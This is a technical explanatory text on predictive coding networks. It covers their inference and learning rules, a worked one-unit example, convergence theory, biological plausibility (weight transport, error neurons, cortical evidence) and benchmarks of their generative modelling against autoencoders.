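Write $a_l = W_l x_{l-1}$ for the total input to layer $l$, before the activation function. A hidden activity $x_{l,i}$ affects the energy in two places, its own error and the errors in the next layer, which it helps to predict. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_{l,i}} = \epsilon_{l,i} - \sum_j W_{l+1,ji}\, f'(a_{l+1,j})\,\epsilon_{l+1,j}.$$

Moving against this gradient with step size $\beta$ gives the activity update, here for a whole layer at once:

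$$x_l \leftarrow x_l + \beta\Big(-\epsilon_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(a_{l+1})\odot\epsilon_{l+1}\big]\Big).$$

The first term pulls each activity towards its own prediction. The second pulls it towards values that would reduce the next layer's error. For example, if a unit in the next layer is more active than predicted, the second term raises the activity of the units that excite it and lowers the activity of those that inhibit it. A free output layer has only the first term because there is no next layer, and a free layer 0 without a prior has only the second.

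The weight $W_{l,ij}$ connects unit $j$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $i$ of layer $l$, and it affects only one error, $\epsilon_{l,i}$. Its gradient is therefore a single product:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W_{l,ij}} = -\,\epsilon_{l,i}\,f'(a_{l,i})\,x_{l-1,j}, \qquad \Delta W_l = \alpha\,\big[f'(a_l)\odot\epsilon_l\big]\,x_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

Each weight changes by the product of the error it contributes to, its input activity, and the slope of the activation function. If any of these is zero, the weight does not change.

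Some papers apply the activation function to each unit's activity before the weights act. In *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics*, for example, the prediction is $W_l f(x_{l-1})$. The weight update is then the error times $f(x_{l-1})$, with no slope term, and the activity update uses the slope of $f$ at the unit's own activity.

### A worked example

The network with one latent unit has input $x = 1$, weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, and target $y = 4$. The forward pass sets $z$ to 1 and predicts an output of 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first update is

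$$z \leftarrow 1 + 0.1\,(-0 + 2\times 2) = 1.4 .$$

The table continues from there. Its last two columns show how far each weight would move, before multiplying by the learning rate, if inference stopped at that point.

| Inference steps | $z$ | Hidden error | Output error | Energy | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.68 |
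| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| Equilibrium | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Each step halves the distance between $z$ and 1.8. At equilibrium, the hidden error pulls $z$ down with strength 0.8 and the output error pulls it up with strength $2 \times 0.4$, so the two pulls cancel. Inference has moved part of the output error into the hidden layer, where the update to $w_1$ can use it. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) plots the same shift in a four-layer nonlinear network, where the output energy fell throughout inference while the energy of the hidden layers rose.

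With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.08 and 2.072. The energy at $z = 1.8$ drops from 0.4 to 0.296, and a new forward pass predicts 2.24 instead of 2. The prediction is still well short of 4, but one example should not change the weights too much, because the network uses the same weights for all the others.

### Expectation-maximisation

If we knew the correct hidden activities for each example, training would be easy, because each layer could learn separately to produce its own targets. Millidge and colleagues treat those activities as missing data, which expectation-maximisation (EM) is designed to handle. The E-step uses the current model to infer a probability distribution over the missing values. The M-step then chooses the parameters that maximise the average log probability of the complete data under that distribution.

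In a PCN, the inference phase is an approximate E-step and the learning phase is an approximate M-step. The E-step keeps only the most probable activities, so the weight update omits the posterior variance. The M-step is one small gradient step. A full M-step on the example would hold $z$ at 1.8 and set $w_1 = 1.8$ and $w_2 = 2.22$, which would fit this example perfectly but might fit the next one badly. EM with a partial M-step is called generalised EM.

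Each phase lowers the same energy if its steps are small enough, but the energy may still rise from one cycle to the next because a new batch brings new data. Even with the same data, a nonlinear network that restarts from a forward pass can settle into a higher minimum than before. Starting from the previous equilibrium would avoid this, but it would require storing the hidden activities for every training example.

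The alternation also explains why the learning phase can treat the activities as constants, although the equilibrium shifts whenever the weights do. The full derivative of the equilibrated energy is

$$\frac{dE^*}{dW} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial W} + \frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\,\frac{dx^*}{dW}.$$

At equilibrium $\partial E/\partial x$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the simple local update is the exact gradient of $E^*$.

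### Stopping inference early

That argument fails if inference stops too soon. The weight update still lowers the energy at the current activities, but it no longer follows the gradient of $E^*$. In the table, stopping after one step gives $w_1$ half the change it should get and $w_2$ more than twice the change it should get. If inference stops at the forward pass, only $w_2$ is trained.

Deeper networks make this worse. After feedforward initialisation, the output error moves back only one layer per inference step, so the first weight matrix receives no signal until step $L-1$. The signal is also weak when it arrives, because each layer multiplies it by $\beta$. With ten weight matrices and $\beta = 0.1$, the signal that first reaches layer 1 after nine steps has shrunk by a factor of a billion, ignoring the effect of the weights and slopes. It then takes more steps to build up.

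*Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) reports a similar limitation for its own variant, which is designed to match backpropagation's gradient at equilibrium. The gradients can still be misaligned after a finite number of steps, and deeper networks need more steps to align them. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) also finds close agreement with backpropagation in wide nonlinear networks only when the activities seem to have reached equilibrium.

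It is hard to tell whether the activities have settled. A common test is whether their gradients are close to zero, but Innocenti warns that this is not enough. Near a minimum, the gradient is roughly the distance to it times the curvature. In a direction with curvature 0.001, an activity can be a full unit from its equilibrium and have a gradient of only 0.001. Running a fixed number of steps makes the amount of computation predictable. Some variants change the weights after every step or train a second network to supply better starting activities.

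### Classifying, generating and filling in

A network trained to map images to labels classifies an image with layer 0 clamped to that image and the output left free. This takes no iteration, because the activities would settle to those of an ordinary forward pass. In the proof by Millidge and colleagues, a free output moves only towards its own prediction, so its error is zero at equilibrium. The last hidden layer then receives no error signal from the output, so its error is zero too, and the same argument applies to each earlier hidden layer. The hidden activities at test time therefore differ from those used to update the weights during training, which were also influenced by the label.

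A network trained in the generative direction, from labels to images, can produce an image with a forward pass from a clamped label. This gives only one image per label, because the pass computes the mean at each layer. Sampling from the full model also requires adding Gaussian noise at every layer. Classifying with this network is slower, because the image is at layer $L$ and the network has to settle to infer the label at layer 0.

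A PCN fills in missing values by leaving them free. Suppose that $z$ in the example also predicts a second output with weight 3, and that this output is missing. The free output follows its prediction until its error is zero, so it does not affect where $z$ settles. The observed output alone brings $z$ to 1.8, and the missing value settles at $3 \times 1.8 = 5.4$. In a damaged picture, the visible pixels likewise determine the latent activities, which determine the missing pixels.

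The energy also shows why a trained classifier tends to produce nonsense images when run in reverse, a process that *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) calls an approximate inversion. If every layer is invertible, only one input gives zero energy for a given output. But a classifier might map 784 pixels to ten labels, so a huge number of images give zero energy for the same label. Without a prior on the pixels, the realistic ones have no lower energy than the rest.

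### When the activities converge

In a linear network with a clamped input, the energy is a quadratic bowl in the free activities and has exactly one minimum. Millidge and colleagues derive each layer's equilibrium from its neighbours:

$$x_l^* = (I + W_{l+1}^{\top}W_{l+1})^{-1}\big(W_l x_{l-1}^* + W_{l+1}^{\top}x_{l+1}^*\big).$$

Gradient descent reaches this minimum if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The curvature in the example is $1 + w_2^2 = 5$, so the limit is 0.4. A step size of 0.2 would reach 1.8 in one step, and 0.3 would overshoot but still converge. Above 0.4, each overshoot would be larger than the last. If $w_2$ grew to 4 during training, the limit would fall to about 0.12.

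Nonlinear networks have weaker guarantees. With infinitesimally small steps the energy never increases, but the activities can end up in a poor local minimum. This can happen with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a popular activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. If $w_2$ in the example is changed to $-2$ and the output unit uses a ReLU, its input at $z = 1$ is $-2$, so it predicts 0. The ReLU's slope there is also 0, so the large output error has no effect on $z$. Inference stops immediately with an energy of 8, although $z = -1.4$ would bring it down to 3.6. The zero slope also prevents $w_2$ from changing.

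Frieder, Pinchetti and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Bad Predictive Coding Activation Functions*, examined a toy PCN and then tested several activation functions on two image datasets. ReLU performed worst and also had the largest drop relative to ordinary gradient-based training. Dead ReLUs block learning in backpropagation too, so the larger drop suggests that PCNs have an additional problem with them.

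It is easier to prove that a network has a unique equilibrium when no target is clamped. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives such a proof for a network whose layers form a loop, assuming that each trip round the loop brings any two states closer together. If the network's functions are also smooth enough, the activities converge to that equilibrium from any starting point.

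Frieder and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *(Non-)Convergence Results for Predictive Coding Networks*, studied PCNs as machine learning researchers use them. They proved that the activities converge for any input, in both prediction and training, if the weights and initial activities are small enough. Contrary to a common belief, they also found a small PCN that doesn't meet these conditions and fails to converge. Its fixed point becomes unstable through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, which creates a closed curve around the point. Activities on this curve stay on it and never settle.

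A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation differs from the growing overshoots caused by too large a step size, because it requires complex eigenvalues, which make the activities spiral. Gradient descent on a fixed energy has only real eigenvalues if all the activities are updated simultaneously from their current values, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric. The counterexample therefore probably depends on a different update scheme. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) describes Frieder and Lukasiewicz as analysing variants of predictive coding that approximate backpropagation, which would be consistent with this explanation.

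Later stability bounds are broader but rest on strong assumptions. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia, 2024) treats the energy as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system reaches its resting point. Its theorem requires the activation function and its first few derivatives to change at a bounded rate, which rules out ReLU. It also requires the output energy and the hidden energy to each be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the example, the hidden energy is zero at $z = 1$ but the output energy is zero at $z = 2$, and their sum never falls below 0.4. The theorem can therefore apply to a training example only if the network already fits it exactly.

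Mali and colleagues also prove that weights return exponentially fast to a trained solution after a small disturbance, again assuming that the energy has its minimum at a single point. But in the example, any pair of weights with $w_1w_2 = 4$ fits perfectly, so learning does not correct a disturbance along that curve. In their experiments, PCNs using ReLU or tanh varied more between runs than those using TeLU, a newer smooth function. Tanh also satisfies their smoothness conditions, so smoothness cannot fully explain the difference.

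### When the weights converge

Even perfect inference does not guarantee that training produces useful weights. Millidge and colleagues argue that training converges to a critical point of the backpropagation loss, where the gradient is zero. They assume a small learning rate, inference that reaches equilibrium, and starting activities from which the output energy can only fall. Feedforward initialisation satisfies the last condition because the hidden errors start at zero and so do not oppose this fall.

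However, the proof equates the loss with the output energy, and *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* points out that the two are equal only at the forward pass. In the example, the output energy at equilibrium is 0.08, while the loss is 2. The learning phase descends the equilibrated energy, which for a linear network is the squared-error loss rescaled by a factor that depends on the weights. Here the factor is one fifth, so the equilibrated energy is 0.4.

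The difference does not matter if the network can fit all its data exactly, because zero energy implies zero loss. Millidge and colleagues trained a PCN on a single image of a handwritten digit, and the gradient of the backpropagation loss fell to about $10^{-16}$, which is zero up to rounding error. This result confirms convergence when the two objectives agree.

Backpropagation and predictive coding behave differently when the same input appears with different targets. In the one-latent-unit network, backpropagation can stop once $w_1w_2x$ equals the average target. In a PCN without a penalty on large weights, the missing variance term lets $w_2$ keep growing, so the weights never converge even though the predictions approach the average target.

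## What each synapse needs to know, and whether a brain circuit could supply it

The main attraction of predictive coding is that its updates are local, but researchers differ in how strictly they define "local". The strict definition requires every quantity in an update to be present at the connection or unit that changes, while a looser one allows quantities from anywhere in the adjacent layers. With suitable wiring, the weight update of a PCN comes close to meeting the strict definition. The activity update meets only the looser one, because it reuses the weight of a different connection.

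Take the connection from unit $j$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $i$ of layer $l$. These are the quantities that the two updates require:

| Quantity | Which update uses it | Where it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Activity $x_{l-1,j}$ | Weight | On the sending side of the connection |
| Error $\epsilon_{l,i}$ | Weight and activity | On the receiving side, and also at units $i$ and $j$ |
| Slope $f'(a_{l,i})$ | Weight and activity | Wherever the error is multiplied by it, before the result reaches the connection or unit $j$ |
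| Weight $W_{l,ij}$ | Activity of unit $j$ | On a return path from $i$ to $j$ |

Neither update uses the loss or any weight from a more distant layer. The error still depends on the whole network, because settling spreads the influence of the clamped layers. The updates are local because the information they need is available at the synapse, even if it originated elsewhere.

### Value units and error units

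The usual proposal for a brain circuit represents each unit of the network with two neurons or groups of neurons. A value unit carries the activity and an error unit carries the prediction error:

```
value unit j     —— W, subtracts ——→   error unit i   ←—— 1, adds ———————   value unit i
(layer l-1)      ←—— W, adds ———————   (layer l)      —— 1, subtracts ——→   (layer l)
```

The connection that carries the prediction now ends on an error unit, so it has the activity at one end and the error at the other. Apart from the slope, the weight update is the product of these two values. Neuroscientists call such a rule Hebbian.

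The error unit has an awkward job. It has to apply $f$ to the prediction and then subtract the result from the activity, so it cannot simply add up its inputs. It also has to send the plain error to its own value unit but the error times the slope to the preceding layer. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, argue that error units in classical models behave like "linear, one-to-one pseudo-compartments" of the value units, and not like separate neurons. They propose a related circuit in which large neurons in layer 5 of the cortex hold the values and neurons in layers 2 and 3 hold the errors. (These are layers of tissue within one cortical area, unlike the layers of a PCN.)

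### Weights that have to match

Synapses transmit in one direction, so the return path needs its own synapses, with the same weights as the prediction path. This is the weight transport problem, which backpropagation also has.

The example with one latent unit shows how much the match matters. If the return weight is 1 instead of 2, $z$ settles at about 1.67 instead of 1.8, and $w_1$ changes by 0.67 instead of 0.8, which is still in the right direction. If the return weight is $-0.25$, $z$ settles at 0, and $w_1$ changes by $-1$, which moves the prediction away from the target. Below $-0.5$, the activity never settles.

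For backpropagation, one workaround is feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights tend to align with the random ones, but the method does badly on hard visual tasks. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) instead trained the backward weights and came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark.

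Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models*, tried the same idea in a PCN. Their network had layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 units, with either ReLU or tanh as its activation function. It learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images in each dataset. The activities had 100 steps to settle before each weight update, and the results are averages over five runs. The return weights $B_l$ started at random values and then changed by

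$$\Delta B_l = \alpha\,x_{l-1}\big[f'(a_l)\odot\epsilon_l\big]^{\top}.$$

Accuracy was almost identical to that of a network with exactly matching weights, for both activation functions and both datasets.

This rule gives the return weight the same change as the prediction weight, so with equal learning rates the difference between them never shrinks. The weights become similar only if their shared changes grow large compared with their random starting values. Kolen and Pollack's 1994 algorithm removes the initial difference by making both weights decay. But it still requires two separate synapses to change identically, and real synapses vary.

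### Spike-based alignment learning

Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, avoid the need for identical changes. They consider two neurons, A and B, that connect to each other and fire partly at random. If the connection from A to B is stronger, B tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. Each synapse has access to both neurons' spikes, so their timing gives it information about the other synapse's weight.

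Spike-based alignment learning (SAL) weakens a synapse when its sending neuron fires shortly before its receiving neuron, and strengthens it when they fire in the opposite order. When two neurons are connected in both directions, the stronger synapse is weakened more than it is strengthened, on average. If both synapses follow the rule, their strengths converge to their mean. If only the return synapse follows it, its strength converges to that of the forward synapse, which remains free to learn the task. The rule needs random firing, because without it a weak synapse might have no measurable effect on spike timing.

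The match is exact when each spike has a rectangular effect on the receiving neuron. With more realistic shapes, the match depends on how readily the two neurons fire. The average deviation stays below 10% if the effects are brief. Longer effects cause larger deviations, but the signs of the two weights always agree.

Gierlich and colleagues tested SAL in three settings. In networks of seven spiking neurons that learned a probability distribution, it corrected mismatched weights and restored learning. In a model of a cortical circuit with a chain of two neurons, it reversed return weights that had started with the wrong sign. In an image classifier, it trained the return weights of the last three layers. This training took place in a separate spiking network that ran before each pass through the training data. On three image datasets, SAL was more accurate than feedback alignment and slightly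 better than two other alignment methods. Backpropagation was still the most accurate, as the University of Bern acknowledges in its press release, *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026).

None of these networks was a PCN, and SAL would need modification to fit the standard circuit of value and error units. SAL makes the two connections between a pair of neurons equal in strength and sign. But in a PCN, the two connections between a value unit and an error unit need equal strengths and opposite signs, one excitatory and the other inhibitory. SAL would therefore drive the return weights towards the wrong sign. It suits circuits where the forward and return connections should have the same sign, as in the cortical model that Gierlich and colleagues used.

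### Activation slopes

It is unclear whether a neuron can compute the slope of an activation function. Millidge and colleagues left the slopes out of both updates, and accuracy hardly changed, except for a slight loss with tanh on FashionMNIST.

A likely reason is that the slopes of ReLU and tanh are never negative, so dropping them changes the size of each error's contribution but does not reverse it. Dropping the slope can even help. In the earlier ReLU example with $w_2 = -2$, the zero slope left $z$ stuck at 1, but without the slope, $z$ moves to $-1.4$, where the energy is lowest. With tanh, however, the activities generally no longer settle at a minimum of the energy, and the weight update is no longer the energy's gradient.

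Max and colleagues keep the slope $f'(u)$, where $u$ is a value neuron's voltage, and suggest how an error neuron could estimate it. A small random fluctuation $\xi$ in the voltage changes the value neuron's firing rate by about $\xi f'(u)$. If the error neuron filters out the slow part of this signal and averages the size of the fast part, the result is proportional to the slope. In a simulation of one value neuron and one error neuron, this estimate closely followed the true slope for several activation functions.

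### One-to-one wiring

Each error unit is supposed to receive the activity of exactly one value unit. It is hard to see how a developing brain would create such precise wiring, let alone maintain it. Millidge and colleagues therefore connected every value unit in a layer to every error unit in the same layer, through a matrix $\psi_l$:

$$\epsilon_l = \psi_l x_l - f(W_l x_{l-1}).$$

The network failed to learn at all when $\psi_l$ was fixed at random values. With such wiring, each error unit compares the prediction for one unit with a mixture of all the activities in the layer. When the network learned $\psi_l$ too, accuracy with ReLU matched that of the one-to-one network, and accuracy with tanh levelled off slightly lower. Gradient descent on the energy changes $\psi_l$ in proportion to $-\epsilon_l x_l^{\top}$, although the paper prints the rule without the minus sign.

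Max and colleagues used looser wiring that was not learned, keeping a preferred partner for each neuron and adding random connections to all the others. Their network learned to produce ten digit images, one for each label, about equally well with any combination of 500 or 1,000 value neurons and 500 or 1,000 error neurons in its hidden area. Extra value neurons always helped, but extra error neurons helped only if there were already enough value neurons. The task did not test generalisation, because the network had to reproduce only the ten images it trained on.

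Millidge and colleagues also combined all their changes in one network. The table compares each version with a standard PCN. The paper reports accuracies only as learning curves, not as numbers.

| Change to the PCN | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Learned return weights | Almost identical | Almost identical |
| No slopes | Little change | Slightly worse on FashionMNIST |
| Learned error connections | No loss | Slightly worse |
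| All three together | Unstable, diverged | Slightly worse, still high |

The abstract's claim that these features can be removed "without noticeable harm" is therefore too strong for the combined network. The paper suggests that ReLU diverged because its output has no upper limit.

The tests are also easy. Max and colleagues point out that an earlier cortical model with three areas could have reached the same accuracy on MNIST without its first area. Good results on MNIST therefore do not prove that useful errors reach the early layers. A deeper network on a harder task would be a better test of the relaxed PCN.

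### Errors below zero

A neuron can't represent a negative prediction error directly as a firing rate, because firing rates can't go below zero. One solution is to use separate neurons for positive errors, where the activity exceeds the prediction, and negative errors, where it falls short. A prediction then has to inhibit the first group and excite the second, so one weight in the equations becomes several synapses that have to stay consistent.

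An error neuron could also fire at a baseline rate when the error is zero and signal negative errors by firing less. The receiving neurons would then have to subtract the right baseline. Max and colleagues leave the problem of signed errors open and let their error neurons have negative outputs, but one of their experiments suggests that a baseline would be fragile. Their network tolerated large random differences between value neurons, but even small differences between error neurons disrupted learning. They traced this to shifts in the error neurons' offsets, which can reverse the sign of an error, as a drifting baseline would.

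Real neurons are also generally either excitatory or inhibitory (Dale's law), whereas the weights in a PCN can change sign during learning. Gierlich and colleagues show that a direct excitatory connection and an indirect inhibitory one can together act as a single weight of either sign. Max and colleagues do not model this restriction.

### Learning without a separate phase

The standard algorithm changes the weights only after the activities have settled. A brain would need either a signal that they have settled or a way to learn continuously.

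Continuous learning works reasonably well if each input lasts much longer than the activities take to settle. Suppose the weights in the one-latent-unit example change slightly at every inference step, too little to affect the activities. Over 100 steps, the total change in $w_2$ is about 5% larger than if every step had used the equilibrium activities, and the change in $w_1$ is 2% smaller. Over ten steps, the change in $w_2$ is 47% too large and the change in $w_1$ is 20% too small. Deep networks settle more slowly, so they would need longer inputs or faster neurons.

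Max and colleagues address the lag between a neuron's input and its voltage. In their model, a neuron's firing rate depends on both its voltage and how fast that voltage is changing, which compensates for the lag. All the neurons and plastic synapses update continuously, with no separate phases. When they trained networks to imitate randomly generated networks of the same size, their method matched backpropagation at every depth they tried. On the deepest task, neither method made good use of all five areas.

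This result shows that a circuit with error neurons can learn without phases. Unlike a standard PCN, the circuit sends errors directly from the error neurons of one area to those of the next, without recomputing a difference between activity and prediction in each area. The simulations used noisy copies of the forward weights as the return weights and did not learn them.

### What recordings of the cortex show

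Recordings from mice provide good evidence for some of the signals that predictive coding requires. Raltschev, Kasavica and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down modulation of sensory processing and mismatch*, taught mice that a sound predicted a touch on their whiskers. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the posterior parietal cortex responded when the touch did not come or had an unexpected strength. Some activity there also reflected the expectation itself, and inhibiting neurons that project to this area from the motor cortex suppressed that activity.

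The responses also have some of the expected quantitative properties. *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability* (2025) reports that responses in the same part of the cortex grow in proportion to the difference between the expected and actual touch, for both positive and negative errors. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* (2025) examines neurons that respond to mismatches between running and sound. The 5% with the strongest responses became more active when the mice started to run and less active when a sound played. A neuron that subtracts the sound from a prediction based on movement would behave this way.

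Experiments with unexpected tones are harder to interpret. A rare tone produces an ordinary sensory response as well as any positive error. It also replaces the expected tone, which could produce a negative error. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* (2025) therefore studies responses when a sound is left out of a predictable sequence, so no new sound can cause them. *Strong connections of locally clustered neurons in the upper-layer cortex* reports that researchers have not yet established how the circuit behind responses to surprising tones works.

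A mismatch response alone doesn't show which computation produced it either. *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors* cautions that different mechanisms can produce similar responses. For example, *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (2025) describes a different model, which learns to predict upcoming inputs. The model reproduces recordings from the mouse visual cortex in which mismatches excited most neurons in layers 2 and 3 and inhibited almost all in layer 5.

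The evidence for the weight update is weaker still. Jiang and Rao cite evidence that unexpected stimuli drive learning, but almost any rule that learns from errors, including backpropagation, would predict this. A direct test would have to measure how much individual synapses change, and show that the change follows the product of the sending neuron's activity and the receiving neuron's error and reverses when the error changes sign. None of these recordings does this. Gierlich and colleagues say that existing data lack the resolution to confirm or rule out the proposed circuits for carrying errors, including the mechanisms that would keep their weights matched.

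Max and colleagues propose more practical experiments. If their model is right, blocking the connections from layers 2 and 3 to layer 5 should stop layer 5 neurons from learning, and adding noise to the error neurons should do more damage than adding the same noise to the value neurons. Positive results would support the idea that the teaching signal comes from error neurons, but a standard PCN also learns from error neurons. The wiring between areas would distinguish the two models better, because error neurons project to the next area's value neurons in a standard PCN and to the next area's error neurons in the model by Max and colleagues.

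## How well predictive coding learns to model unlabelled data

A good generative model of images can reconstruct an image from the latent activities inferred for it, fill in missing parts, assign high probability to unseen images of the same kind, and generate realistic new images. Standard PCNs are good at reconstructing and completing images but much worse at generating them, largely because they leave out the posterior variance. Adding noise to inference restores this variance and improves the samples, but requires more inference steps.

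### Edges in natural images

*Predictive coding in the visual cortex* (1999) describes the network that Rao and Ballard trained on natural images. At the lower level, each group of units predicted the pixels in one small patch of the image. A higher level covered several neighbouring patches and predicted the activities of the lower groups.

After training, the lower units had receptive fields (the part of the image, and the pattern within it, that drives each unit) like those of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Each unit responded best to an edge or bar with a particular position and orientation.

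The error units also reproduced end-stopping. Some cortical neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their receptive field, even though the part inside the field is the same. This happens in the model because edges in natural images tend to be long. When a bar continues into the neighbouring patches, the higher level predicts the middle of it well, so the error there is small. A short bar breaks the usual pattern and leaves a large error. The effect depended on feedback from the higher level and appeared with both Gaussian and sparse priors on the activities.

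End-stopping is good evidence that the network learned a real regularity of natural images. But a model can represent edges well and still assign high probability to arrangements of edges that never occur, so receptive fields alone are not enough to judge a generative model.

### Scores on small black-and-white images

Ororbia and Kifer (2022) measured this more directly in *The neural coding framework for learning generative models*. They used four datasets: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing, handwritten Japanese characters, and silhouettes of objects. Every pixel was either black or white.

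The study tested four predictive coding networks (PCNs). One followed Rao and Ballard's model and another Friston's. The other two used learned return weights, left out the activation slopes, and made units within a group compete so that only a few stayed active. The most elaborate network also had connections that skipped a layer. Each network ran 50 inference steps per image.

Most of the baselines were autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers, called a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Backpropagation trains both. A regularised autoencoder mainly learns to rebuild its input. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also pushes the codes towards a chosen prior distribution, so that one can sample new codes from the prior. An adversarial autoencoder does the same using an extra network trained to distinguish the codes from samples of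 the prior. All the neural models had about the same number of weights.

The table gives test results for two of the datasets, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | MNIST, reconstruction error | MNIST, negative log probability | FashionMNIST, reconstruction error | FashionMNIST, negative log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised autoencoder | 60.9 | 117.0 | 102.7 | 138.8 |
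| VAE | 75.5 | 100.1 | 121.6 | 127.6 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 73.5 | 94.4 | 132.9 | 130.9 |
| PCN, Rao and Ballard | 66.5 | 102.2 | 95.8 | 136.6 |
| PCN, Friston | 47.3 | 101.9 | 81.7 | 133.5 |
| PCN, competition and skip connections | 44.9 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 130.0 |

On all four datasets, a PCN had the lowest reconstruction error. A model trained by backpropagation gave the test images the highest probability, but the gaps were small. On the silhouettes, the best PCN scored 40.8 and the adversarial autoencoder 40.7. The PCNs were also better than the autoencoders at filling in the right half of an image, which Ororbia and Kifer attribute to iterative inference. However, the autoencoders seemed to do better at producing each class of image as often as it occurs in the data.

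Two choices in the method probably helped the PCNs' probability scores. After every weight update, Ororbia and Kifer rescaled each column of every weight matrix to length 1. This stops the weights from growing without limit, which they can do when the variance term is missing. The rescaling is not local, because it requires information from many synapses at once. After training, they fitted a mixture of 75 Gaussians to the top-layer activities of each model and sampled from this mixture. The scores therefore apply to a PCN with a new prior, not to the model that the PCN's energy defines.

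### Reconstruction and memory on colour images

Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, extended the reconstruction test to colour images. They compared three-layer PCNs with autoencoders that had a three-layer encoder and a three-layer decoder. A PCN needs no encoder because inference finds the code, although this takes many steps for each image.

On CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), the PCN's mean squared error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0033 for the autoencoder. The PCN did slightly worse than the autoencoder on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), at 0.0067 against 0.0062, and also on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Incremental predictive coding, which changes the weights after every inference step, had lower errors than both methods on the colour images, at 0.0013 on CelebA and 0.0055 on CIFAR-10.

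Predictive coding networks may not need many inference steps to reconstruct images well. In *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave each layer a trainable memory that provides starting activities for a new image. On FashionMNIST, this network produced clear reconstructions after three inference steps, while networks that started from zero or random activities were still improving at 20.

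The benchmark also tests associative memory, the ability to recall a stored image from a damaged copy. Pinchetti and colleagues trained PCNs on 50, 100 or 250 images, then showed them the same images with added noise or with the bottom half missing. They could see no difference between a recalled image and the original when the mean squared error was below 0.005, and every network they tested met this standard. With 250 stored images, increasing the hidden units from 512 to 2,048 reduced the error from 0.0039 to 0.00002 for images with missing halves, but only from about 0.0010 to 0.0009 for noisy ones.

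This ability is useful, but it's different from modelling a distribution. A network that could only recall its 250 training images would get a perfect score but be a very poor generative model.

### Why good reconstructions can come with bad samples

Reconstruction starts from latent activities that inference has fitted to a particular image, while sampling starts from activities drawn from the prior. The two can give very different results if the inferred activities do not follow the prior distribution.

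A network with one latent unit shows how this happens. Let $z$ have a prior with variance 1, let $y$ equal $wz$ plus noise with variance 1, and let the data have mean 1 and variance 5. The correct weight is $w = 2$ and the correct prior mean is 0.5. Now suppose the weight grows to 10 and the prior mean shrinks to 0.1, so the average prediction is still 1.

| | $w = 2$ | $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
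| Variance of the model's samples (data: 5) | 5 | 101 |
| Variance of the inferred activities (prior: 1) | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The larger weight makes reconstruction 400 times better but ruins the samples. Inference now needs only tiny shifts in $z$, so nearly all the activities it finds lie within 0.5 of the mean. The prior still has a standard deviation of 1, so most samples of $z$ take values that real observations rarely produce.

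The last row of the table also shows why it helps to fit a new prior after training. Sampling $z$ from the distribution of inferred activities gives predicted outputs for $w = 10$ with a variance of 4.9, close to the correct 5. In a network with many latent units, the new prior has to capture how all the top-layer activities vary together, which is a separate modelling problem.

Oliviers, Bogacz and Meulemans (2024), in *Learning probability distributions of sensory inputs with Monte Carlo predictive coding*, trained this one-unit network on data with mean 1 and variance 5. Under standard predictive coding, the model learned the correct mean, but its weight diverged for every starting point they showed, so the variance of its samples kept growing during training.

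### How a variational autoencoder keeps the variance

A VAE avoids this problem by minimising the variational free energy with the variance included. One can write the same free energy that underlies predictive coding as

$$F = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(y|z)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big].$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the data from sampled values of $z$. The second keeps the approximate posterior close to the prior. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, which define a Gaussian $q$.

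Training a VAE requires the derivative of an average over random samples. The VAE computes this by writing each sample as $z = m + \sqrt{v}\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. The randomness is in $\xi$, which does not depend on the weights, so backpropagation can pass derivatives through $m$ and $v$ to the encoder. The same backward pass trains the decoder.

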